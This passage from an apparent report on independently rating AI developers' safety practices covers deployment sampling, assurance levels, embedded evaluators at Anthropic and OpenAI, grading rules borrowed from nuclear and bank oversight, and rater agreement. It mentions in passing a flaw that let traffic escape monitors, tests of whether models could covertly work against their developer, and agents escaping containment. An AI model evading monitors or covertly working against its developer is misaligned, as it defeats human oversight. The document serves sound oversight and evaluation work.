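Sampling fails if the developer supplies an incomplete list. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 deployments are unmonitored security tests, and the developer leaves them off because it doesn't think of tests as deployments. The other 9,000 all have monitors, so even a sample of 5,000 from the list would contain no unmonitored deployments. The rater would report an upper bound of 4.9% or lower on the unmonitored share when the true share was 10%. With a complete list, 60 draws would have included at least one unmonitored test 99.8% of the time.

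This can happen even if the developer is honest. If Anthropic had made such a list from the traffic labels that METR found a way to remove, the list would have missed the same traffic as the monitors. METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so an outsider who received only the list would have been unlikely to spot it.

Letting the developer pick the sample is even worse. The developer could choose 60 monitored deployments from a complete list, but the formula is valid only if every deployment has the same chance of selection. A helpful employee who picks "typical" examples causes the same problem unintentionally.

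A rater can check the developer's list of deployments against records that the monitoring team doesn't control, such as bookings of computing power, network logs and the passwords issued to agents. The developer should then freeze the list before the rater samples from it using its own random numbers. If the developer can't produce records for some of the sampled deployments, the rater shouldn't replace those deployments with easier ones. If records are missing for three of 60 sampled deployments and the rest are clean, counting all three as unmonitored gives a cautious upper bound of about 12% on the share of deployments that are unmonitored.

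### The four AI Assurance Levels

How much of this checking a rater can do depends on its access. Brundage and colleagues set out what an auditor sees, and can conclude, at each of their AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Access and assumptions | What the auditor can conclude | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Yes, as the peak of existing practice |
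| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements | More about risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Makes fewer assumptions | Findings on the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | No |
| AAL-4 | Makes the fewest assumptions, and doesn't assume the company is honest | As AAL-3, and can rule out deception serious enough to matter | No |

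For example, a developer might claim that every internal agent has a monitor. An AAL-1 auditor might test the monitor and accept the developer's word that it runs everywhere. An AAL-2 auditor might draw its own sample of deployments and interview on-call staff. An AAL-3 auditor might rebuild the list of deployments from computing records rather than start from the developer's list. At AAL-4, an auditor would have to establish that the developer had no hidden computers and hadn't staged the records, which nobody currently knows how to do for a company of this size.

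Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI generally. A rating of practice probably needs AAL-2, because a rater can't grade an on-call rota by examining one system. Until the higher levels are feasible, a developer willing to deceive the rater on a large scale could still get a grade it doesn't deserve.

A single rating could rest on different levels of assurance in different areas. A rater might have spent months with the monitoring team but seen only a summary of how the developer protects its model weights. The rater should print the assurance level beside each area's grade so that readers don't trust the two grades equally.

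### What access exists now

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested models over the internet. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that such evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time.

Access to companies themselves has grown quickly since then. Four developers shared non-public information for METR's frontier risk report of May 2026, which is the closest thing yet to evidence gathered for a rating. The report was also an early use of AEF-1, a standard set of terms for outside evaluations.

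The first two embedded assessments, at Anthropic in March and at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, went deeper but covered much less. OpenAI first gave the outside investigators two days on site, then invited them back twice. They could question staff about how OpenAI had compiled its data, and they asked for fuller transcripts after finding limitations in the first set. But they couldn't query the model involved or look directly at data from the relevant infrastructure.

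In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, both promised to admit embedded assessors. Two proposals for how to do it properly appeared within days. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, set out five:

- Evaluators are independent of the company and control what they write.
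- The company admits several organisations with different expertise, and lets them disclose their disagreements.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak to the board without going through management.
- The company can't retaliate against them for unflattering findings, whether by suing them or by cutting their funding.
- Their access matches that of highly privileged employees, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

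Charnock and colleagues, writing for the research organisation GovAI, agree on most of this. They also want assessors to work inside companies continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. A named senior employee should be accountable for the developer's response, and serious or unresolved concerns should go to the board or another oversight body. The developer should then publish which recommendations it will adopt.

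Continuous access would let a rater on a fixed cycle watch an area between full reviews and test whether repairs had worked. But every developer would need its own team of assessors, and few organisations have enough people to staff them. Charnock and colleagues accept flexible visits, repeated periodically and after incidents, as an interim arrangement.

### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic announced the arrangement on 15 October 2026. METR can assess the company's models, incidents and safety practices, which cover most of the areas a rater would grade.

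Anthropic's staff may share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

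These terms nearly meet the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions on access and publication. They are weaker on variety of evaluators, because METR is the only organisation in the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier system. Organisations in the middle tier get less access but can publish without permission. Those in the bottom tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic has also begun talks with other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face.

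The arrangement is too new for anyone to know how well it works. Anthropic allows its engineers to speak freely to METR, but they may still hesitate to criticise a colleague's project to someone who will publish a report.

### OpenAI's four assessors

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November 2026 and said the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement among AI companies. The terms differ a good deal between organisations. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the announcements at length.

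| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; agreed claims, models and periods; only staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | METR sets the priorities within that run; a broader test of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope |
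| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; approved models, documents and researchers; no public results on models used only internally; follow-up of about eight weeks planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers; will publish some findings |

These engagements would mostly help a rater grade alignment assessment. METR's planned second assessment would add evidence on monitoring. None of the four organisations is tasked with assessing incident response, the security of model weights or the safeguards on released products, and thezvi points out that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A rater might learn a lot about OpenAI's models from the resulting reports but still be unable to grade most of the seven areas.

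Other critics focus on assessors' access to employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told the US broadcaster NPR that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. She said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to report that a manager had ignored an alert would probably hesitate.

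Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired call the programme a retreat from Altman's promise of "employee-like access". One of them, Tomek Korbak, was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. All three have a quarrel with the company, so their view of its motives deserves some caution, but the published terms do fall well short of an employee's access. According to thezvi, the stated reason for firing them was improper sharing of information in an outside safety collaboration. The firings may make remaining staff more guarded with assessors.

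OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments. Assessors can ask for staff who aren't on the list, and OpenAI has a procedure for giving them an official statement about something they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, the company's frontier assurances lead, said it was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The reply about standards is only partly convincing. No agreed standard existed, but the AI Evaluator Forum had published its conditions two months earlier, and Anthropic had already agreed to something close to them. But OpenAI brought in four organisations with different methods, while Anthropic gave its fullest access to only one. OpenAI also lets METR decide what to look for within the training run, which is more independence than a typical contractor gets.

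The first published results come from work that began before either programme. In October, METR and Redwood released a summary of their test of OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers hadn't verified the fixes. METR's study of Anthropic, which produced the productivity figures above, followed in November after 11 weeks of work. These results suggest that a few outsiders can find important things in a few weeks, though the researchers didn't try to judge a whole company's safety work in either project.

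### Keeping secrets

Developers have good reasons to protect much of the information a rater needs. Anyone who stole a detailed account of the gaps in a company's monitoring would know how to exploit them. Raters are targets too. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

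One answer is to read the material on site. During the test of OpenAI's monitoring, the company escorted both researchers and gave them devices that never left the premises. Charnock and colleagues describe similar arrangements in other fields. European Central Bank inspectors work in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting, with read-only access to its systems. In American patent cases, experts read a company's source code on secured computers and take no copies, and every inspection is logged.

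On-site reading lets a developer show more than it would send by email, but it has drawbacks for a rating. A second assessor who wants to check the first one's work has to travel to the same room. A developer that logs every file the assessors open can tell what they are investigating, and an escort knows whom they meet. A rater should at least insist that staff can speak to it somewhere else, without an escort.

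A rater can sensibly reduce the risk of a leak by sharing sensitive information with fewer of its staff, but then fewer colleagues can notice a mistake. Apollo Research, for example, tries to limit such information to as few people as is practical.

Redaction comes later, when the rater publishes. OpenAI received a 61-page report on its monitoring, while the public got a broad summary. The researchers had agreed not to independently disclose what OpenAI removed from the summary, so a reader can't tell whether anything important is missing. METR handled this better in the report on the Hugging Face attack, which it opened by stating that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted.

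Such a statement can't solve every problem. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that Anthropic removed from the November study some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details would help competitors speed up too, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His reason is plausible, but readers have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust, and a rater that often asks for that much trust will need a very good reputation.

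A developer may also worry that a court could demand a rater's files. Charnock and colleagues cite the bank Capital One, which a federal court ordered to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. With California suing OpenAI, company lawyers will probably want assessors to write down as little as possible. A rater needs detailed notes to defend a grade, so it should settle before the first visit who keeps them and what happens if a court demands them.

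### Recording that a developer refused

Charnock and colleagues recommend that a developer grant any request for information unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and that it explain that reason to the evaluator. A rater should also keep a log of its requests, with the date, the exact request, the developer's answer and reason, anything the developer offered instead, and any question the rater could not answer as a result.

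For example, an entry might record that on 3 March the rater asked for a list of every agent run in the past 90 days. The developer left security tests off the list, citing intellectual property, and offered only the total number of them. The rater therefore could not determine whether monitors ran on those tests. A reader can learn a lot from such an entry even though it reveals nothing confidential.

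The log should distinguish a refusal from a record that doesn't exist, because the two suggest different faults. If no list of runs exists, the monitoring team may not know what it is supposed to monitor. Technical infeasibility, one of the grounds on which OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo, is harder to classify. The rater could ask an engineer to demonstrate the difficulty, or request a smaller extract. The rater also needs the log to decide consistently how a refusal should affect the grade.

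Apollo's terms bar it from publishing something it learned only from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. A rater could usefully adopt this rule for interviews and add a deadline, so that a developer can't avoid a published refusal by never replying. When a remark is unconfirmed, the rater should also look for records, since Apollo's terms let it publish anything it can establish independently.

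Sometimes the rater will have to decline to judge. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists Claude Opus 4.6 among the models Apollo has looked at and states that Apollo declined to provide any formal assessment. When a rater declines, the published entry should include the reason, so that readers know whether the evidence was inconclusive or the developer withheld it.

Charnock and colleagues also mention exit clauses, which would let a developer withdraw before an evaluator publishes its findings. These might persuade a nervous company to take part in a first trial. In a regular rating, a developer could use them to keep its worst results from being published, so the contract should at least allow the rater to announce that the developer withdrew and how much of the evaluation had been completed.

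## Turning the evidence into a grade and keeping it current

A rater has to decide which level its evidence supports. Two careful people can read the same alert logs and choose different levels, and the developer will usually argue for the higher one.

### From separate grades to an appeal

A good grading procedure starts before anyone sees the results. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors register their questions, measures and criteria for success in advance, as scientists often do with experiments. This prevents raters from deciding afterwards that a disappointing test didn't matter. Some questions will only occur to raters once they are inside the company, so they should be free to add those questions and record the date of each addition.

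Three raters could then grade each area independently. At least one should have done the fieldwork, because some of what an assessor learns on site is never recorded, and at least one should not have, because people who spend months with a team tend to start liking it. Each rater should read some of the original records, since grades based on the same summary are less independent than they look.

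Each rater also writes down which record satisfies each condition of the level. Suppose a developer's monitors missed 200 overnight test runs. One rater considers this a single lapse and puts monitoring at level 2 on the five-level scale. Another thinks overnight tests are a kind of activity that nobody monitors, and chooses level 1. Their written reasons show immediately what they disagree about. This step is weaker than it looks because people often pick a grade first and find reasons for it later. Asking raters about the conditions before the level helps a little, although an experienced rater will know which level the answers lead to.

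When raters discuss a disagreement, they should find out whether one of them missed a record or whether the level's wording is ambiguous. If the wording is ambiguous, they have to agree on one meaning and apply it to every developer they grade. The usual danger is that the most senior or most confident person wins. The junior rater can speak first to reduce this risk, and the rating body should keep the original grades on file whatever the group decides.

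If the raters still disagree, they could vote, as SALP boards did. It seems best to vote on each condition rather than on the grade, and to publish any dissent. Always taking the lowest grade would let one harsh rater decide the grade. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), NRC staff who disagree about whether a fault at a plant is minor must now convene a review board, and a director at headquarters must approve the result. This should make decisions more consistent across regions, but it gives the final decision to someone further from the evidence.

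Next, the developer corrects the facts. Brundage and colleagues want companies to be able to point out errors and supply missing context at set points, with their responses on the record. A rater could send its findings of fact before it reveals the grade, so that the two sides argue about whether a monitor ran on the 200 tests rather than whether the company deserves a 2. A developer will still correct only the errors that hurt it. It may also send a thousand pages on the last day, or fix the fault and call the finding out of date. A fixed closing date for evidence deals with most of this, and repairs after that date can count in the next cycle.

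Developers should be able to appeal a grade only on the grounds that the raters got a fact wrong or misapplied a condition, and people who had no part in the grade should decide the appeal. Even a fair appeal system can push grades upwards, because developers won't appeal grades that are too high. Suppose that of 100 grades, ten are one level too low and ten are one level too high, so the errors cancel out. If appeals correct eight of the low grades, the average grade will be 0.08 of a level too high. The appeal panel should also re-examine a random sample of the grades nobody appealed, and be able to lower them.

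### Replacing the panel with rules

This procedure still depends heavily on judgement. The NRC tried to reduce that dependence when it introduced the Reactor Oversight Process in April 2000. According to the NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Basis Document* (2024), critics had found the agency's earlier assessments subjective and unpredictable. The heads of regional offices could overrule the senior managers who decided which plants belonged on a national watch list.

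NRC staff first proposed scoring every inspection finding and adding up the scores. The commissioners had doubts about the scoring, and the industry proposed using measurable indicators instead. After a four-day public workshop and a six-month trial at two sites in each region, the NRC settled on a mixture of indicators and inspections.

*Oversight of Nuclear Power Plant Safety Has Improved, but Refinements Are Needed* (2006), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office, describes how the mixture works. The NRC divides safety into seven "cornerstones", such as preventing events that upset the reactor and keeping emergency systems ready. Every quarter, each plant reports performance indicators, such as the number of unexpected reactor shutdowns. Fixed thresholds determine whether each indicator is rated green, white, yellow or red, in order of increasing concern. According to Lochbaum's *Reactor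 Oversight Process* (2016), the NRC used past data to set the line between green and white so that 95% of reactors were on the green side.

Inspection findings get the same colours by a different method. When an inspector finds a fault, NRC staff first decide whether it is more than minor. If it is, they choose the colour by estimating how much the fault raised the risk of an accident. A green indicator therefore means acceptable performance, while a green finding means a fault that added very little risk.

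A table called the action matrix then determines what the NRC does:

| Column | What puts a plant there | NRC response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything is green | Ordinary inspections |
| 2 | One white, or two in different cornerstones | Also checks the plant's repairs |
| 3 | Two whites in one cornerstone, any three whites, or one yellow | Also investigates how far the problem extends |
| 4 | One red, several yellows, or two whites or a yellow in one cornerstone for at least five quarters | Also sends a team to examine the whole plant, and may order a shutdown |
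| 5 | The margin of safety is unacceptable | Orders the plant to change or stop its operations |

Anyone who knows the colours can work out which of the first four columns a plant belongs in. A white finding counts for at least four quarters, even if the plant fixes the fault in a week, so that the NRC has time to see whether it was part of a larger problem. Officials can depart from the table in rare cases, with approval from the agency's top manager.

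The rules confine most of the judgement to whether a fault is minor and what colour it deserves. Those questions are easier to argue about than whether a plant is a 2. They also matter a great deal, because the indicators hardly distinguish one plant from another. From 2001 to 2005, only 156 of more than 30,000 indicator reports were not green. Inspectors made more than 4,000 findings in the same period, and about 97% were green. Most of the distinctions between plants came from the other 98 findings.

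### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002 the owner of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of its reactor vessel. Boric acid from cracked tubes had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a lining less than a third of an inch thick remained, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had given way and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC's preliminary estimate was that the lid could have lasted another two to 13 months.

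The acid had been at work for at least four years, so the old system of assessment missed it as well as the new one. GAO's *NRC Needs to More Aggressively and Comprehensively Resolve Issues* (2004) lists the signs that NRC staff had seen:

- Leakage from unidentified sources had been about 0.06 gallons a minute or less. In mid-1998 it rose to as much as 0.8, mostly because of a faulty valve. After workers repaired the valve in 1999, it stayed between 0.15 and 0.25.
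- The air coolers had seldom needed cleaning before 1998. Workers then cleaned boric acid off them 28 times by May 2001.
- Filters on the radiation monitors normally lasted a month. Boric acid clogged the monitors hundreds of times in four years, and the filters also collected rust.
- In 2000, according to a company official, he showed an inspector photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid itself. The inspector didn't remember them, but said he would not have thought them significant.

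After the repair, the leak was well below the NRC's limit of one gallon a minute, so the agency did not pursue it aggressively. But the leak was still at least two and a half times its old rate, so a rule that compared the plant with its own past would have raised an alarm. A rater of AI developers could use both kinds of threshold. For example, the rater could ask why a company closes three times as many alerts without action as it did a year ago, even if the number is within the company's policy.

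The first failure at Davis-Besse was in the inspectors' judgement. They did not know what the rust and acid could mean, and in their 1999 reports they dismissed both as a "distraction to plant personnel". New rules made the problem worse in spring 2000 by limiting inspection reports to issues that were more than minor. The leaks disappeared from the reports, so a specialist who might have understood the signs could no longer come across them there.

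The commissioners had also chosen not to look for this kind of pattern. In 1999 they told staff to stop studying ways to measure the combined risk of many small problems. As a partial substitute, the NRC can single out an underlying weakness for attention if more than three findings in a year have similar causes and it is worried about the plant's progress. But the signs at Davis-Besse weren't findings, so they wouldn't have counted toward that threshold.

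The plant's good reputation also made discovery less likely. The NRC considered the owner a good performer and sent its inspectors to troubled plants elsewhere in the Midwest. *The NRC's Reactor Oversight Process*, a review by the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, describes a loop in which fewer inspections led to fewer findings, which then justified fewer inspections. In March 2001, NRC inspectors concluded that the plant was identifying and fixing its problems properly. A month after the owner found the hole, the NRC held a public meeting to present the plant's results for the previous year, which put it among the best in the country. In August 2002, the NRC refused to let the plant restart until it had repaired its programme for identifying and fixing problems.

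UCS also claims that NRC managers sometimes changed the colour of a finding to suit the number of inspectors available. In one case, it says, managers turned a yellow finding green because they had nobody to send. The evidence is thin, as UCS partly admits. It consists of accounts from unnamed insiders and the similar number of plants outside column 1 in each region, which could mean only that the regions had similar plants. But managers who are short of inspectors do have an incentive to lower a finding's severity, and a small rating body would too. If a low grade commits the rater to months of extra work, someone who won't do that work should approve the grade.

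### Later reviews and the cuts of 2026

GAO concluded in 2006 that the Reactor Oversight Process had improved but still wasn't good enough at catching early decline. The NRC was then adding ways to assess safety culture, and some in the industry objected that this would bring subjectivity back. They were probably right, but only a knowledgeable person would have worried about the early signs at Davis-Besse.

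Lochbaum, who followed the NRC for UCS and had been scathing about SALP, called the process the second-best thing the agency had done in four decades. He liked its quarterly updates and the fact that it required the NRC to act. Under SALP, nearly two reactors a year had to close for more than a year to fix accumulated safety problems. In the first 16 years of the new process, only two reactors in total had to do so. Lochbaum acknowledged that this drop could mean the NRC had become less aggressive, but he thought the agency might also have made its expectations clearer, so that owners fixed problems sooner.

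Judgements about what counts as minor continued to cause problems. NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) reports that the regions differed in how many green findings they recorded, with the widest gap in 2013. Training narrowed the differences, but staff still considered the screening questions open to interpretation. New screening rules that took effect on 18 May 2026 add numerical thresholds and more specific questions, and the NRC no longer treats a minor fault as a finding. These changes should improve consistency, but they could also hide a problem that develops slowly, such as a leak, unless somebody reviews the minor faults together.

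The NRC is also inspecting less. Staff told regional offices in July 2025 to inspect the minimum number of items instead of the usual number, and the commissioners approved larger cuts in March 2026. Together with planned changes to security inspections, these cuts reduce direct inspection hours by 38%. Congress and the president had told the agency to make its oversight more efficient.

Staff argued that the plants had become safer. Emergency reactor shutdowns have roughly halved since the early 2000s, and events that could have led to an accident have fallen by about 60%. These figures are fairly good evidence because they don't depend much on what inspectors notice, although they wouldn't necessarily reveal slow damage like the corrosion at Davis-Besse. Counts of green findings are weaker evidence. Between 2015 and 2020, faults found by inspectors fell far more steeply than those revealed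 by equipment failures, which suggests that inspectors had partly changed what they wrote down. Staff recognised this and gave green findings less weight.

Some of the cuts affect checks that Davis-Besse needed. Staff recommended fewer hours for reviewing boric acid corrosion, which may be reasonable because many plants have installed lids made of more resistant alloys. The commissioners also moved the team inspection of how plants find and fix their own problems to a three-year cycle, with two fewer inspectors (NRC's *Staff Requirements*, 2026). They ordered a later review of the combined effect of the changes, and staff can restore inspections if safety declines significantly, although the NRC will by then have fewer inspectors on site to notice a decline.

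In April 2026 the commissioners also agreed that the NRC would stop running the mock attacks that test plants' guards. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that by 2028 the plants will run these drills themselves while the NRC watches. An AI developer that ran the tests of its own monitoring while outsiders watched could not reach level 4 on the five-level scale, because outsiders would no longer choose the attacks.

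A rater of AI developers could borrow only some of the NRC's rules. It could fix how conditions add up to a level, as the five-level scale does, and leave people to judge whether each condition holds. It should also do a minimum amount of checking in every area, however good the last grade was. Colouring each finding by risk would be much harder, because nobody has a reliable way to calculate how much an unmonitored test adds to the chance of a disaster. A rater also couldn't set thresholds from past data as the NRC did, because the NRC had 103 reactors to compare, and a threshold that 95% of companies pass is almost meaningless with nine developers.

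### One grade for the whole company

The action matrix also combines many results into one, and no number of green findings can make up for a red one. US bank supervisors use a looser method called CAMELS after its six components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners grade each component from 1, the best, to 5. They then use their judgement, rather than averaging the components, to give the bank a composite grade on the same scale, with special attention to management.

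A formula for the composite grade can't do much to correct an overly generous grade on a critical component, as happened with Silicon Valley Bank. Its supervisors at the Federal Reserve rated it satisfactory overall until the summer of 2022, when they lowered the grade because of weak management and risk controls. They still rated its handling of interest-rate risk, the component closest to the cause of its eventual failure, as satisfactory, although rising rates were sharply reducing the value of its bonds. They were planning to lower that grade too when depositors rushed to withdraw their money and the bank failed in March 2023.

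Even accurate area grades can produce a misleading total. Suppose a developer gets these levels in the seven illustrative areas:

| Area | Level |
|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | 4 |
| Alignment assessment | 4 |
| Containment of training and test environments | 3 |
| Monitoring of internal agents | 4 |
| Security of weights and infrastructure | 0 |
| Deployment safeguards | 3 |
| Incident response | 3 |

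The levels add up to 21, so the average is 3.0. Anyone who broke in could steal the model and run it without its safeguards, but a customer would reasonably take a 3.0 to mean the company is well run. The average also treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, which the definitions of the levels don't justify.

Giving security more weight helps only a little. If it counts three times as much as each other area, the overall grade is still 21 ÷ 9, or 2.3. To bring the grade down to 1, security would have to count 15 times as much as each other area. At that weight, a developer with perfect security and zeros in every other area would score 2.9.

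Capping the overall grade at the lowest area grade solves this problem. The developer in the example would get 0. But so would a company with no safety work at all, and neither would gain anything by improving an area that wasn't its worst. The cap is also sensitive to grading mistakes. Suppose a company deserves a 3 in every area, and each grade independently has a 10% chance of being one level too low. The chance that at least one of the seven grades is too low, giving the company an overall 2, is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%.

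A compromise is to round the average to the nearest level but never let it exceed the worst area by more than one level.

| Rule | Developer in the example | 3 everywhere, with one area wrongly graded 2 | 0 everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0 |
| Security counts three times | 2.3 | 2.7 to 2.9 | 0 |
| Cap at the worst area | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Rounded average, at most one level above the worst area | 1 | 3 | 0 |

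The compromise handles all three cases sensibly. However, the one-level allowance is arbitrary, and even a 1 might be too high for a company with no security.

Publishing no overall grade avoids these difficulties and is probably the best choice for a board, which needs to know about the 0 more than it needs a summary. But other people will then calculate their own averages, as a trade newsletter did with SALP grades. A rater that expects this could instead publish the compromise grade, always with the worst area named beside it.

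### When the developer refused

Suppose the same developer refuses to show the rater any evidence about its security. If the rater treats the area as missing, it averages the other six and gets 3.5, which rounds up to 4. The worst remaining area is a 3, so the cap allows a 4. The developer has raised its overall grade from 1 to 4 by withholding evidence. Even with a plain average, a company raises its score by hiding any area that scores below the average of the others.

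Counting the refusal as 0 removes that incentive. Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do, with arbitration if the company objects. But readers would take a published 0 to mean that the company has no security, which the rater doesn't know. The 0 would also punish a developer that had a good reason to refuse. A company should be very reluctant to share detailed plans of its defences, and a rater shouldn't push it to choose between a bad grade and a greater risk of theft.

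A separate mark, such as "refused", is more accurate. It has to look different from the mark for an area the rater had no time to examine, or readers will confuse the two, as they could with the "N" that the NRC gave Peach Bottom. The mark alone doesn't determine the overall grade, because the developer in the example could deserve anything from 1 to 4, depending on the hidden level.

The rater could combine these approaches. If the developer has no good reason for refusing to show evidence, the rater prints "refused" beside the area and counts it as 0 in the overall grade. If the developer has a good reason and can offer no safer way to show the evidence, the rater prints "not assessed" and withholds the overall grade.

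Most refusals will be partial, and the level definitions can cover many of them. For example, level 2 for monitoring requires the rater to confirm coverage with its own sample of runs, so a developer that won't provide a full list of runs can't get above level 1, however good its other evidence is. The rater doesn't have to guess what is missing from the list.

### How long a grade should last

The evidence behind a grade is older than the report's publication date. Suppose a rater gathers evidence from January to April and publishes its grades at the end of June, after corrections and appeals. With a 12-month cycle, readers will rely on those grades until the end of the following June, when the newest evidence will be 14 months old and the oldest 18 months. With an 18-month cycle, the evidence will be 20 to 24 months old when the next grades are due. The developer may have replaced its best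 model several times by then.

A shorter cycle costs more. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit at AAL-2, the level of access a rating of practice probably needs, would cost $1 million or more and take several months. At that price, grading nine developers would cost at least $9 million a round, and on a six-month cycle, staff at each company would be dealing with assessors almost all the time.

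Updating the grade more often doesn't help without new evidence. The NRC recalculated its rating of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant every quarter, but the inspection reports it used left out the leaks.

It makes more sense to check some things more often than others. Brundage and colleagues propose deep reviews once or twice a year, shorter ones after events such as releases and incidents, and automated monitoring for changes in settings and behaviour. For a rating, this could mean one full round a year, with rules for reopening a grade in between.

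Each grade would then come with the conditions on which it depends. The examples below are illustrative:

| Area | The grade assumes that | The rater reopens it if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | The developer has tested its most capable internal model | Staff start using a more capable model before testing it |
| Containment | The barriers are the ones the rater examined | An agent gets out, or engineers redesign the test network |
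| Monitoring | The monitors catch planted misbehaviour by current models | A new model gets past them, or agents start a kind of work that no monitor covers |
| Incident response | The same team works under the same rules | A serious incident occurs, or the company cuts or merges the team |

When one of these events happens, the rater should mark the grade "under review" the same day and re-examine only what the event calls into question. Otherwise, readers could rely for months on a grade the rater no longer trusts. The AI Safety Index's July 2026 grades for OpenAI, for example, did not reflect the Hugging Face break-in.

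Too many triggers would also be a problem, because if every new model reopened every grade, most grades would be under review most of the time. Brundage and colleagues warn against overreacting to changes, and note that nobody has agreed how large a change in an AI system should be before an auditor reassesses it. One solution is to repeat a key test instead of the whole assessment. When a developer starts using a new model internally, the rater could plant the same kinds of misbehaviour with that model and keep the grade if the monitors still catch about as many.

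Grades also need an expiry date, because the next round might never happen if a developer withdraws or the rater runs out of money. A rater could replace each grade with the word "expired" 15 months after publication. Without such a rule, a company that did well once could keep quoting the result for years and would have a good reason to delay the next visit.

Developers will have to report most of the events that reopen a grade, and the contract should require them to do so within days. Events that nobody at the company considers important are harder to handle, such as the three early warnings at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in. A rater that copied the NRC's rule about similar findings would have needed more than three findings before acting. The rater would do better to ask for the list of minor incidents every month and have someone who understands agents read all of it.

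## Checking that raters agree and that grades predict failures

A rater could follow a careful grading procedure and still publish grades that are little better than guesses. It should therefore check whether independent raters agree and whether the grades predict later failures. Agreement is fairly easy to test because it only takes a second panel, but testing prediction takes years and a failure record that the graded companies don't control.

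### Measuring agreement

Suppose two panels separately grade nine developers in seven areas, so that each panel gives 63 grades. This table, with invented numbers, shows how often they agree that an area has reached level 2:

| | Panel B: level 2 or above | Panel B: below level 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A: level 2 or above | 35 | 7 | 42 |
| Panel A: below level 2 | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| Total | 42 | 21 | 63 |

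The panels agree on 49 of the 63 areas (35 + 14), or 78%, but they would often agree by chance because each puts two-thirds of the areas at level 2 or above. If both panels assigned grades at random in those proportions, they would on average both choose "level 2 or above" for 42 × 42 ÷ 63 = 28 areas and "below level 2" for 21 × 21 ÷ 63 = 7 areas, for a total of 35 matches.

The usual correction, Cohen's kappa, divides the matches beyond chance by the largest number of such matches there could have been:

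κ = (49 − 35) ÷ (63 − 35) = 0.5

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. The Institute for Work & Health's *Occupational Health and Safety Management Audit Instruments* (2005), a review of research on workplace safety audits, notes that researchers generally want at least 0.70, so these panels would fall short. On a scale with several levels, weighted kappa treats a one-level disagreement as less serious than a three-level one. Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction for any number of raters.

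Two raters can agree on most items and still show no agreement beyond chance. Kuusisto (2000), in *Safety management systems*, rated 30 safety activities at an American company and gave 24 of them the top mark. The company's own evaluator gave the top mark to all 30. They agreed on 80% of the activities, but kappa was zero, because anyone who gave every activity the top mark would have matched Kuusisto's ratings that often without assessing the company. If most developers end up at the same level, two panels rating them could easily get a similar result. A rater should therefore publish the raw agreement as well as kappa.

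### Hospital inspectors in England

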